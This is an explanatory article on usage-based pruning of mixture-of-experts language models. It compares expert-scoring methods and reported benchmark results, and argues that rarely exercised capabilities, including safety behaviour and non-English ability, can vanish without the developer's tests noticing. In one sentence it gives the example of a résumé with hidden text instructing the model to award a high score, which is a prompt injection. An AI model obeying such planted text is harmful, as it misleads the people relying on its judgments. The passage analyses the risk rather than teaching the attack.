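# Usage-based pruning and the silent loss of rarely exercised capabilities

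## Pruning a model by how often its parts are used

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller or faster by deleting some of its parts. In usage-based pruning, developers run the network on a sample of inputs, record how much it uses each part, and delete the parts it uses least. This can halve the size of a large language model without any new training. But it risks removing some of the model's many abilities that few real requests call for, such as refusing to help with a crime or answering in a minority language, because these abilities may depend on parts that stay idle throughout the sample.

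### What pruning saves and what it removes

People usually prune a model to save memory. A graphics processor (GPU) has to hold all of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before the model can answer anything. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) gives a figure of 61.1 gigabytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba with about 30 billion weights. Rasymas and Kvedaras work for Hostinger, a web-hosting company that uses language models in its products. The weights share the GPU's memory with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each conversation in progress, so the size of the model largely determines how many GPUs a company has to pay for to run a busy service. Individuals also have limited memory, and in *Pruning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for RTX 5090*, fengwang cut down a related model for a single consumer graphics card.

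The gain depends on which parts are removed. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) set half the individual weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Memory use stayed at 20.39 gigabytes because the zeros were still stored, and speed rose only slightly, from 41,498 to 42,337 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). With the zeros in a fixed pattern of two in every four weights, which GPUs can exploit, speed rose to about 71,000 tokens per second, but memory use still did not fall.

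Deleting larger units does shrink the model. jesusluque, in *qwen3 30b topiary*, kept between 576 and 704 of the 768 neurons in each of a model's subnetworks. Cyronius, in *Qwen3.6 27B A2.8B*, removed ten of 40 layers and then spent about $53 on computing time for recovery training, which is further training to restore the quality lost in pruning.

Quantization and distillation also compress models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and in the comparison by von Rad and colleagues it brought the Llama model down to 10.53 gigabytes. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". It is slow, at 120 hours or more in the same comparison, against 41 seconds for the quickest pruning method. Developers often combine both methods with pruning.

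Quantization, distillation and pruning differ in what they damage. Quantization keeps every part of the model but makes each one slightly less exact, while a distilled student's abilities depend on what it was trained on. Pruning removes some parts completely and, without recovery training, leaves the rest unchanged, so the entire loss falls on whatever depended on the removed parts.

Short definitions of pruning tend not to specify the inputs on which a developer should measure a part's impact. For example, a survey for practitioners, *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), defines pruning as removing parameters that have minimal impact on performance, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) defines it as removing weights or channels that "contribute little to the output". In practice, developers measure the impact on a usage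 sample, which most papers call the calibration set and which may come from public datasets or logged traffic. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, drew 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens each, about two million tokens, from public collections of web text, code and other material. Rasymas and Kvedaras used 5,666 conversations from Hostinger's own products.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

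Most recent work on usage-based pruning concerns mixture-of-experts models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of these layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few experts for each token.

Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains the routing step by step. The router multiplies the token's representation by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities; in Qwen3-30B-A3B, *k* is 8 out of 128. Each of these experts computes an output, and the layer adds the outputs together after multiplying each by its gate weight, a number that comes from the router's probabilities:

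*y*(*x*) = Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) *E*ⱼ(*x*), summed over the chosen experts *j*

Here *x* is the token's representation, *E*ⱼ(*x*) is the output of expert *j*, and *g*ⱼ(*x*) is that expert's gate weight. Many models rescale the gate weights of the chosen experts to sum to one.

Only a few experts work on any one token, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts account for 116 of the 122 billion weights in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and that deleting half of them would free about 115 gigabytes. Pruning experts saves only memory. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) points out that the pruned model still runs *k* experts per token, so it computes as much as before.

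Another reason experts suit usage-based pruning is that the router's choices already record which experts are used. Tseng and colleagues describe a procedure that most methods share. The developer runs the usage sample through the model, uses statistics from that run to give each expert an importance score, and deletes a fixed fraction of the experts in each layer, starting with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the number of tokens that activated the expert. Others also take into account how strong its output was.

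Training normally includes a penalty that pushes the router to use experts evenly, but it only partly works. Chen and Yao recorded routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, over 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. Use was uneven, yet no layer had more than one expert that never ran. Almost all of the least used experts are therefore still used sometimes, and deleting them removes something the model was doing.

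### What happens to a token whose expert is gone

After pruning, the router selects from the remaining experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with four experts, two of which run for each token. In the example, expert 1 has been pruned when a token arrives for which it has the highest probability.

| Expert | Router's probability | Gate weight in the original model | Gate weight after deleting expert 1 |
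|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.571 | (deleted) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.2 | not chosen | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.1 | not chosen | not chosen |

Expert 3, which previously just missed the cut, now runs in place of expert 1, and the layer rescales the two gate weights to sum to one. Subtracting the new output from the old one gives the error:

(0.571 *E*₁ − 0.400 *E*₃) − 0.171 *E*₂

The bracketed part is the substitution error, the difference between the lost contribution and its replacement. The last term is the renormalization error, which arises because expert 2 now has a larger weight than before. Lasby and colleagues argue that substitution causes most of the error, since rescaling changes only the strength of the surviving outputs, not their direction. Ali and colleagues found an exception in two models trained without rescaling their gate weights, where introducing the rescaling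 after pruning lowered benchmark accuracy by between 0.8 and 8.5 points.

Other designs keep the original routing and replace the deleted expert with something that needs less computation, such as the expert's average output over the usage sample. With either design, the layer produces an output of the normal shape and raises no error, so the model continues to generate text even if the replacement is poor.

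How much pruning hurts performance on a text depends on how often the text's tokens would have gone to deleted experts. Chen and Yao calculated that keeping the half of the experts that Wikipedia text used most preserves 88.8% of the routing for that kind of text, but only 38.0% of the routing for code.

### A simple case: Qwen3-16B-A3B

A simple example of the method is kalomaze's *Qwen3-16B-A3B*, a hobby project on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. kalomaze started from Alibaba's 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and ran a personal, "fairly diverse" collection of data through it. A modified version of vLLM, a program for running language models, measured how likely each expert in each layer was to activate. A script then exported a new model without the 64 least used of the 128 experts in each layer, and reordered the router to match the remaining experts. The new model has 16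 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are still used for each token. kalomaze did not retrain it. The model's page lists no test scores, and its only remark on quality is that the model can still write "semi-coherently".

With 8 of 128 experts running per token, the average expert activates on 6.25% of tokens. Suppose that one expert runs on every token of some unusual kind of text and on nothing else, and that such text makes up 0.1% of the sample. The expert's activation probability is then 0.1%, about a sixtieth of the average, so it will almost certainly be in the half that the script discards, however essential it is to that text. An expert that also ran on ordinary text would survive. Whether a rare skill survives pruning therefore depends on how the model distributes it among its experts, which can't be determined from activation counts alone.

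### The argument for silent loss

The worry about rarely exercised capabilities, meaning things the original model can do that few real requests call for, comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The importance score reflects use on a sample.
2. Some rarely exercised capabilities depend on parts that the sample seldom uses.
3. Deleting those parts disables the capability.
4. The tests that the developer runs before release do not exercise the capability.

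Therefore the model loses the capability silently.

The premises must all hold for the same capability in the same model. A rare skill that depends on frequently used experts satisfies some of them, and so does a common skill that depends on rarely used experts, but the two together do not amount to a silent loss.

Premise 1 is true of usage-based pruning by definition, but how much it matters in practice depends on how closely the sample resembles the requests the model will later receive. Pruning based on kalomaze's personal collection would probably keep different experts than pruning based on Hostinger's logged conversations.

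Premise 2 is about the model's internals and could be false, since a capability may be spread over many experts that also do everyday work. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) offers some support for the premise. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the 75% of experts with the highest activation probability reduced performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. The paper concludes that seldom used experts hold specialised skills. This evidence is indirect, because mathematics is not a rare request and a mathematics test was enough to reveal the loss.

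Premise 3 can fail even where premise 2 holds. The replacement expert may do nearly the same job as the original, or the capability may get worse without disappearing. A developer may also restore the capability through recovery training, with or without knowing that it was lost.

Premise 4 concerns the developer's testing habits more than the model. Von Rad and colleagues compared 17 combinations of model and compression method and found no correlation between how much general performance and how much safety a compressed model kept (coefficient −0.04). They warn that a model can pass every capability benchmark after its resistance to manipulation has "silently degraded". Their pruning removed individual weights, not experts, and some of the 17 combinations used quantization or distillation instead, so the finding is relevant to testing habits in general but provides little evidence about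 usage-based pruning in particular.

"Silent" here means unseen by the tests that the developer actually ran. It does not mean small, and it does not mean impossible to detect. Results from Lasby and colleagues make the distinction concrete. They applied kalomaze's rule, deleting the least frequently used experts, to Qwen3-30B-A3B, with use measured on domain-specific data, and scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

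| Test | Original model | 25% of experts deleted | 50% of experts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.452 |
| Creative writing | 0.811 | 0.807 | 0.677 |
| Mathematics | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.865 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.483 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts changed the scores for code, creative writing and mathematics by at most 0.005, but lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.121. A developer who tested only the first three might reasonably have released the model. Answering multiple-choice questions is an ordinary skill with well-known benchmarks, so anyone who ran them could easily have found this loss, but a rarely exercised capability often has no standard benchmark.

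## Frequency of use and importance when used

"Usage" can mean how often a part runs or how much it changes the output when it does. kalomaze's script measured only how often each expert was likely to run. One expert may run on one token in ten and barely change the output, while another runs on one token in ten thousand and largely determines the output there. Silent loss requires experts that seldom run but matter when they do, so the risk depends heavily on whether such experts receive high importance scores.

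### Three scores and a common formula

For frequency, the formula is just the count *N*ⱼ of sample tokens that the router sends to expert *j*:

frequency = *N*ⱼ

Expert Activation Norm (EAN) adds up the sizes of the expert's outputs instead of counting them. Each output is a list of numbers, and its norm, written ‖*E*ⱼ(*x*)‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

EAN = Σ ‖*E*ⱼ(*x*)‖, summed over the tokens *x* that reach expert *j*

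An expert can earn a high EAN score by running often, by producing large outputs, or both. The third score, REAP (Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning), comes from Lasby and colleagues. It multiplies each norm by the gate weight and then takes an average over the tokens that reached the expert:

REAP = (1/*N*ⱼ) Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) ‖*E*ⱼ(*x*)‖, summed over the same tokens

The product of gate weight and norm comes from a bound on the substitution error. When expert *i* replaces a deleted expert *j*, that error is at most *g*ⱼ(*x*) (‖*E*ⱼ(*x*)‖ + ‖*E*ᵢ(*x*)‖). REAP uses only the deleted expert's part of this bound because the replacement varies from token to token, which makes its norm hard to predict. It divides by *N*ⱼ rather than by the size of the whole sample because, Lasby and colleagues argue, an average over all tokens could mostly reflect frequency and lead to the deletion of specialist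 experts, which rarely run but contribute a lot when they do.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, showed that all three scores are special cases of one formula:

*S*ⱼ(*b*, *α*, *β*) = (1/*N*ⱼᵇ) Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*)ᵅ ‖*E*ⱼ(*x*)‖ᵝ

Setting *b* to 0 gives a sum, which depends partly on how often the expert is used, and setting it to 1 gives an average over the tokens that reached the expert. The exponents *α* and *β* control how much the gate weight and the output norm affect the score, and setting either exponent to 0 removes its factor.

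| Score | *b* | *α* | *β* | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 | Number of tokens |
| EAN | 0 | 0 | 1 | Total output norm |
| Routed Contribution Norm | 0 | 1 | 1 | Total output norm, weighted by gate |
| REAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | Average output norm, weighted by gate |
| Mean Activation Norm (MAN) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Average output norm |

None of these scores accounts for what the replacement expert does. To see how much that matters, Liu and colleagues simulated removing each expert in four models, one at a time, with rerouting included, and added up the resulting change in the layer's output. They compared the resulting ranking with that of the Routed Contribution Norm. The two rankings usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete, and on roughly 85% in the worst case. Ignoring the replacement expert therefore works well for estimating total damage over a sample,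 but the comparison did not cover damage per affected token, which is what matters for a rare capability.

### An example over one million tokens

Suppose a usage sample has one million tokens. Expert A runs on 100,000 of them, with a mean contribution (gate weight times output norm) of 1. Expert B runs on 100, with a mean contribution of 6. The developer has to delete one of these experts.

| Score | Expert A | Expert B | Deleted |
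|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100,000 | 100 | B |
| Summed contribution | 100,000 | 600 | B |
| Average over all million tokens | 0.1 | 0.0006 | B |
| Average over tokens that reach the expert | 1 | 6 | A |

EAN leaves out the gate weight, but it would also rank B last unless B's gate weights were more than 160 times smaller than A's. Averaging over the whole sample doesn't change the order either, because it divides both sums by the same number of tokens, one million. Only the conditional average, taken over the tokens that reach each expert, reverses the order.

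Whether to delete A or B depends on the developer's purpose. Deleting A removes about 167 times as much total contribution as deleting B, so a developer who cares about average quality on text like the sample should delete B. Deleting B affects only 100 tokens, but each loses six times as much as a token affected by deleting A. If those 100 tokens belong to the only medical emergency in the sample, total contribution is a poor measure of the harm.

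The conditional average is a noisy estimate of B's importance because it uses very little data. If B's contribution varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 0.6 for an average over 100 independent tokens and about 2.3 for an average over seven. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and all 100 could come from a single document. A model may have thousands of experts, so some rarely used ones will look important or dispensable by chance.

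The number of visits depends on the sample size, which varies widely between published studies. The table shows the expected number of visits in several of these samples for an expert with B's frequency, one token in 10,000. One of the samples comes from *PRIME* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method that both prunes and merges experts.

| Usage sample | Tokens | Expected visits to expert B |
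|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 65,536 | 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 500,000 | 50 |
| Lasby and colleagues, smaller models | about 2.1 million | 210 |
| Lasby and colleagues, larger models | up to 200 million | up to 20,000 |

If an expert never runs on the sample, *N*ⱼ is zero and the conditional average is undefined. The developer's program has to assign some value, and if that value is zero, the expert is among the first pruned. REAP can protect an expert that rarely runs on the sample, but it has no information about one that never does.

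### What happens when the score changes

Lasby and colleagues compared frequency, EAN and REAP on two very large models without recovery training. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B has 160 experts per layer, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 has 384. Both run eight per token. The usage sample combined web text with code and records of software tool calls and software repairs. The table shows average accuracy on coding tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

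| Model | Experts deleted | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (original: 0.636) | 25% | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| | 50% | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 (original: 0.631) | 25% | 0.284 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| | 50% | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

With half its experts deleted by frequency, Qwen3-Coder could hardly write a working program. With the same number deleted by REAP, its score fell by less than two points out of a hundred. Even with only 25% of its experts deleted by frequency, Kimi-K2 solved none of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It solved 58.0% after REAP, compared with 55.4% before pruning.

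EAN is a sum, so it still favours experts that run often, yet it avoided most of the collapse on Qwen3-Coder. Much of the benefit there must come from measuring the size of the outputs at all, which suggests that REAP's success is not fully explained by its keeping rarely used experts that held the coding skill. On Kimi-K2, REAP was clearly better than EAN, but the two differ in both the gate weight and the averaging, so the comparison cannot show which of these helped.

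Liu and colleagues provide a better test of the averaging. They measured use on C4, a collection of general web text, and deleted a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Computer programs are presumably uncommon in C4, as expert B's tokens are in the example.

| Test | Original | Frequency | EAN | REAP | MAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (eight tests) | 0.737 | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.727 |
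| Creative writing | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.937 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.802 | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Writing code (EvalPlus) | 0.871 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.868 |

The conditional averages largely preserved coding skill in this test, but the sums did not. EAN did no better than frequency on code, whereas MAN, which differs from EAN only in dividing by *N*ⱼ, preserved almost the whole skill. This fits the worked example well, although the coding skill was not traced to particular experts. However, MAN produced the worst creative writing of the four.

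Conditional averaging did not prevent large coding losses in the other three models in the study. On Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B, the coding score fell from 0.867 to 0.254 when experts were pruned by frequency, and the best conditional average raised it only to 0.354. On the smaller OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite models, coding ability almost disappeared under every pruning score. Heavier pruning also caused large losses on Qwen3, where removing half the experts using MAN left the coding score close to zero. Conditional averaging can protect a skill that is uncommon in the sample, but it does not do so reliably.

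The pruned Qwen3-Coder scored 0.010 on coding, a loss that anyone would notice after asking it for a few programs. Almost any benchmark would also have shown a problem, since its multiple-choice score fell from 0.750 to 0.506. The worry about silently losing rarely exercised capabilities concerns mild pruning, where most scores barely move. The frequency column for Qwen3-30B comes closer to that case. A developer who tested only multiple-choice questions, creative writing and grade-school mathematics would have seen drops of at most 0.019, although the model could no longer write code.

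REAP can produce a milder version of the same pattern. With half of Kimi-K2's experts deleted, the model's average code score stayed within 0.007 of the original, but its score for using software tools over several turns of conversation fell from 0.355 to 0.164. EAN did about as badly, at 0.173. The usage sample included records of tool calls, so neither a better way of scoring experts nor some relevant data guaranteed that the skill would survive. Coding and tool use are both common skills, so these results show only how uneven the damage can be.

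### What the least used experts are worth

Many experts in a large model rarely run. Huang and colleagues recorded routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics and classed 24.5% of its experts as having "near-zero usage". The sample was small, and near-zero usage is not the same as no usage. Chen and Yao used a larger sample and a different Qwen model and found hardly any experts that never ran. Still, a developer who deletes the least-used quarter of the experts in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B removes mostly experts from the near-zero group.

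*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* reported that pruning experts can lower a model's scores in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, cut from 32 experts per layer to 24, fell from an average of 77.9% to 64.5% over seven tests of arithmetic and algebra. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, cut from 64 to 48, fell from 79.7% to 69.4% on the same tests.

The losses were concentrated in some tests. DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps, dropped from 82.6% to 49.0%. On MultiArith, a set of simpler word problems, it dropped only from 94.3% to 93.2%. A developer who checked mathematics with MultiArith alone would have missed most of the damage.

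Another comparison in the same experiments suggests that having the full range of experts available matters a good deal. When GPT-OSS kept all 32 experts but ran two per token instead of four, it averaged 70.3%, several points higher than after losing the least used quarter of its experts.

The paper concludes that activation frequency is not a reliable guide to importance, but its results support a weaker conclusion. Deleting the least used quarter of the experts greatly reduced performance. However, the main experiments did not delete a random quarter or the most used quarter for comparison, so deleting the least used quarter may still have done the least damage. The paper also reports a test that ranked DeepSeek's experts by output magnitude, which gave 70.0% instead of 69.4%. The magnitude score averages over every token in a text, including those that never reach the expert, so frequency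 still influences it. This makes it more like EAN than REAP, and the test doesn't show whether averaging over only the tokens that reach the expert would have done better.

Results also vary between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost nothing in mathematics when Lasby and colleagues made the same cut using a sample of mathematics problems. A model with 128 experts per layer may have more experts to spare than one with 32 or 64, and using a sample that matches the test also helps.

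### The case for frequency

Frequency has a sound argument behind it. Deleting an expert harms only the tokens that would have used it, so the average harm over all tokens is the expert's frequency multiplied by the mean harm when it runs. Huang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for replacing experts with similar ones. If *f*ᵢ is the share of the router's weight that goes to expert *i*, *w*ᵢ its weights and *w*ᵢ′ those of its substitute, then

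expected error ≤ *L* Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ′‖

where *L* limits how quickly an expert's output can change as its weights change. A small distortion in a busy expert can then matter more than a large one in an expert that hardly ever runs.

Their method, PRIME, applies this idea by sorting the experts in each layer into those to keep, those to merge into a similar expert and those to delete. The penalty for deleting an expert is a fixed amount multiplied by its frequency of use, so it is close to zero for an expert that is almost never used. To test the weighting, they ran a version that treated all experts as if they were used equally often. With a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts removed, that version scored 66.8% on multiple-choice questions and 80.0% on code, compared with 70.5% and 82.5% when frequency was included. Frequency evidently carried useful information, but because PRIME merges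 experts as well as deleting them, the experiment does not isolate the effect on pruning.

*FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) provides a cleaner comparison. It summarises earlier work as showing that frequency predicts the damage from removing experts well enough for quality to decline smoothly when a developer keeps a moderate share of them. Its own score is based on the fact that a large output does not always have a large effect. A layer adds its output to a running representation of the token, and the next step rescales the result to a standard size. Suppose the running representation is (10, 0). Removing a contribution of (2, 0) leaves (8, 0), which rescales to the same vector as (10, 0). Removing (0, 2), which has the same norm, leaves (10, −2), and rescaling cannot undo the change in direction. FN-Prune measures the squared difference that remains after rescaling and averages it over all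 tokens in the sample.

Li and Xu then deleted the same number of experts from every layer, either by this score or by plain frequency, and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text. With half the experts gone, FN-Prune beat frequency on all three models tested, most clearly on OLMoE, where perplexity was 32.48 instead of 49.14. With a quarter gone, counting tokens worked about as well as the much more careful measurement. FN-Prune did better only on ERNIE, and only slightly (8.27 against 8.50).

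Liu and colleagues found something similar when the usage sample matched the test. When they measured use on programming data and removed the least-used quarter of Qwen3's experts, the coding score fell only from 0.871 to 0.862, slightly better than REAP's 0.852. When they removed half the experts, pruning by frequency scored 0.700, compared with 0.835 for REAP. They recommend keeping frequency in the pruning score when a developer wants to preserve one known skill, and removing it when the model has to remain good at many things.

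The conditional average can also perform badly. When Li and Xu applied REAP to Qwen3-30B-A3B with Wikipedia text as the sample, deleting a quarter of the experts cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.9% to 40.3%, while FN-Prune kept it at 74.4%. This is consistent with the worked example, where the conditional average deletes an expert that serves a tenth of all tokens. But the averaging may not be the only cause. The comparison allowed published deletion methods to spread their cuts unevenly across layers, which could ruin a model in Li and Xu's own experiments, and the type of sample text also matters. In a more controlled comparison on OLMoE and ERNIE, averaging over all tokens gave the best result overall, though a conditional average did better on ERNIE.

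All this evidence for frequency consists of averages over common tests. It shows that frequency is a good guide to average damage when pruning is mild, which is consistent with the argument for silent loss. If deleting the least used experts regularly wrecked ordinary benchmarks, developers would notice and stop. But pruning by a score that preserves average performance, without accounting for how the damage is distributed, could remove expert B without anyone noticing.

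### Experts that others can replace

An expert that makes a large contribution may still be unnecessary, because another expert may be able to make nearly the same contribution. In the four-expert example from Ali and colleagues, if expert 3 were an exact copy of the deleted expert 1, the error would shrink to 0.171 (*E*₁ − *E*₂). The layer would still perform both functions, but in slightly different proportions. REAP would give expert 1 the same score either way, since the score does not depend on the replacement.

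Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, argue that such near-duplicates are common in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They built a 14-number profile of each expert from correct solutions to mathematics problems. Four numbers recorded the kinds of step on which the expert ran, such as setting up the problem or multiplying, and ten recorded how far into the solution it ran. The average similarity between two profiles was above 0.88 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical in shape. They attribute this to the training penalty on uneven use.

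They then repeatedly took the most similar pair of experts in a layer and switched off the less used one. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.6% to 91.9% with 10% of the experts off. According to them, similar experts took over the lost traffic. With 20% off, accuracy fell to 75.7%, so the spare capacity soon ran out. The solutions also grew longer, which accuracy doesn't measure. They averaged 1,658 tokens with all experts on, 1,899 with 10% off, and 2,339 with 20% off.

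This is a real objection to premise 3 of the argument for silent loss, that deleting the parts disables the capability. But the first 10% of experts that Tsao and colleagues switched off had handled 12.6% of all expert activations, more than their share. This suggests that a heavily used expert can be replaceable, but the study provides no evidence that the least used experts are replaceable too. Its profiles record when an expert runs, not what it computes. Both the profiles and the accuracy test use mathematics problems, so two experts that look alike in the study could still differ on other inputs, such as a question in Welsh.

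If replaceability matters, scoring experts one at a time is flawed. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that several high-scoring experts may overlap, while a lower-scoring one supplies something that none of the others can. Their method, OptEP, looks for the set of experts that together best reproduce the original layer's output. A computer can try all 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, but there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128. OptEP therefore gives each expert an adjustable number between 0 and 1, tunes all the numbers together and keeps the experts with the highest values.

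Choosing a set jointly does not by itself protect rare behaviour, because common tokens still dominate the total error. One version of OptEP therefore gives each token *x* a weight of

*w*(*x*) = Σ 1/*n*ₑ, summed over the experts *e* that run on it

where *n*ₑ is the number of sample tokens that reach expert *e*. In the worked example, expert A would add 1/100,000 to the weight of each of its tokens, and expert B would add 1/100, a thousand times as much. The errors on B's 100 tokens would then count as much in total as those on A's 100,000, if their average size were the same.

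The weighting has the same statistical weakness as the conditional average, because a handful of tokens can strongly influence which experts survive. It also depends on the same sample. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues measured use on mathematics problems to make models for mathematics, and on programming problems to make models for code. If no token in the sample reaches an expert, that expert adds nothing to any token's weight, however important it may be for other requests.

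## What the usage sample leaves out

Frequency, EAN, REAP and the other scores weigh the tokens of the usage sample differently, but they all use only those tokens. No formula can therefore distinguish between models that differ only on inputs outside the sample. For example, two models could compute exactly the same thing on every token of the sample, even though a certain expert is essential for answering questions in Welsh in one model and contributes nothing to Welsh in the other. If the sample has no Welsh in it, the expert receives the same score in both models, so the developer deletes it from both or keeps it in both.

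An expert that matters for Welsh may still survive pruning because other text in the sample uses it. Lasby and colleagues deleted 30% of the experts in Kimi-Linear-48B, using sample texts of at most 16,384 tokens, and then tested the model on inputs of up to 131,072 tokens. Its score on one test of long documents went from 0.368 to 0.372, and on another from 0.557 to 0.523. A capability that the sample never exercises can therefore survive almost intact, but only because text in the sample uses the same experts.

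### The chance that a request type is missing

Suppose that a type of request makes up a share *p* of all traffic, and that the developer draws *n* requests independently and at random. Each draw misses the type with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them miss it is

P(absent) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a type occurs once in 1,000 requests, the chance that a sample of 60 prompts contains no examples of it is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. When *p* is small, the formula is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so this chance depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of examples in the sample. A 95% chance of including at least one example requires an *np* of about 3, or about 3,000 requests for this type.

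The table applies the formula to three sample sizes, counting each prompt, text or conversation as one request.

| Frequency of the request type | 60 prompts | 1,024 texts (Lasby and colleagues) | 5,666 conversations (Hostinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.2% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 90.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.5% |

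Real samples are even more likely to miss a rare request type, because requests are not independent. If the 60 prompts came from six users who each sent ten of the same kind, the sample would amount to six draws, and the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 type would rise to 99.4%.

Rare types of request can also add up to a lot of traffic. A service might receive 200 types that each account for one in 1,000 requests and together make up a fifth of its traffic. A random sample of 60 prompts would on average miss 188 of the 200. Whether this does any harm depends on how many of the missed types need experts that other requests seldom use.

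### Sixty prompts from a job-matching service

The released model *gpt-oss-120b-reap-48* shows how well a usage sample of 60 prompts can work for its own task. bryanvine made it from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by keeping the 48 of 128 experts in each layer with the highest REAP scores, which reduced the model from 65.2 to 26.4 gigabytes, small enough for one 32-gigabyte GPU. The prompts came from production use of a service that scores how well résumés match jobs, and the sample also included the reasoning and final answers that the original model generated for them.

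The test replayed 311 production prompts and compared each model's decisions with the recorded decisions. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Kappa against recorded decisions | Agreement with the original model | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 0.485–0.527 | 89.0% (between its own runs) | 100% |
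| 48 experts kept by REAP | 0.508–0.538 | 82.3–83.5% | 100% |
| 48 experts kept by frequency | 0.149 | 64.1% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model | 0.456 | 78.1% | 100% |

By kappa, the model pruned with REAP is as good as the original at this job, but it makes some different decisions. Its decisions differed from the original's on about 17% of the prompts, while two runs of the original differed on 11%. The model's page describes its general ability outside the scoring task as "reduced and unmeasured", which is fair because the model has lost five eighths of its experts and been tested in only one way.

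The replay can miss the same rare types of prompt as the usage sample, because its prompts come from the same service. If both are random draws from the traffic, a type that makes up one in 1,000 prompts has a 69% chance of being missing from all 371. An example might be a résumé with hidden text that tells the model to give a high score. Such a type would most likely affect neither the choice of experts nor the test result, which would satisfy both premises 1 and 4 of the argument for silent loss.

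A sample can also omit something common. When bryanvine measured use on the text of the prompts alone, the pruned model no longer followed the required output format. Every request to the service ends in a structured answer, but a prompt contains only what the user sends, so the experts needed for writing answers were unlikely to score highly. The documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models, includes a tool for the same problem. It has a model write out its reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, about a million tokens in the example, then measures use on that text. Adding generated answers makes the sample cover writing as well as reading, but it doesn't add new types of request.

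### English samples and other languages

runrunway, in *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts*, pruned a much larger model with a much larger sample. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. runrunway kept the 224 with the highest REAP scores, which cut the model from 1.56 terabytes to 475 gigabytes, and did no recovery training. The usage sample had 1.42 million tokens of programming instructions, reasoning and records of coding agents at work, over 99% of it in English.

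The pruned model can still write working programs and reason in English. Asked for a short story in Chinese, it reasoned coherently in English, then produced a heading and repeated a single character about 2,400 times until the output was cut off. runrunway attributes the failure to the sample, arguing that experts specialised in other languages scored near zero and so were removed first.

REAP did not prevent this, even though it does not penalise experts for running rarely and every expert in the model ran on some of the sample. The median expert ran on 21,968 tokens, but almost all of those tokens were English, so the average measured what each expert does for English.

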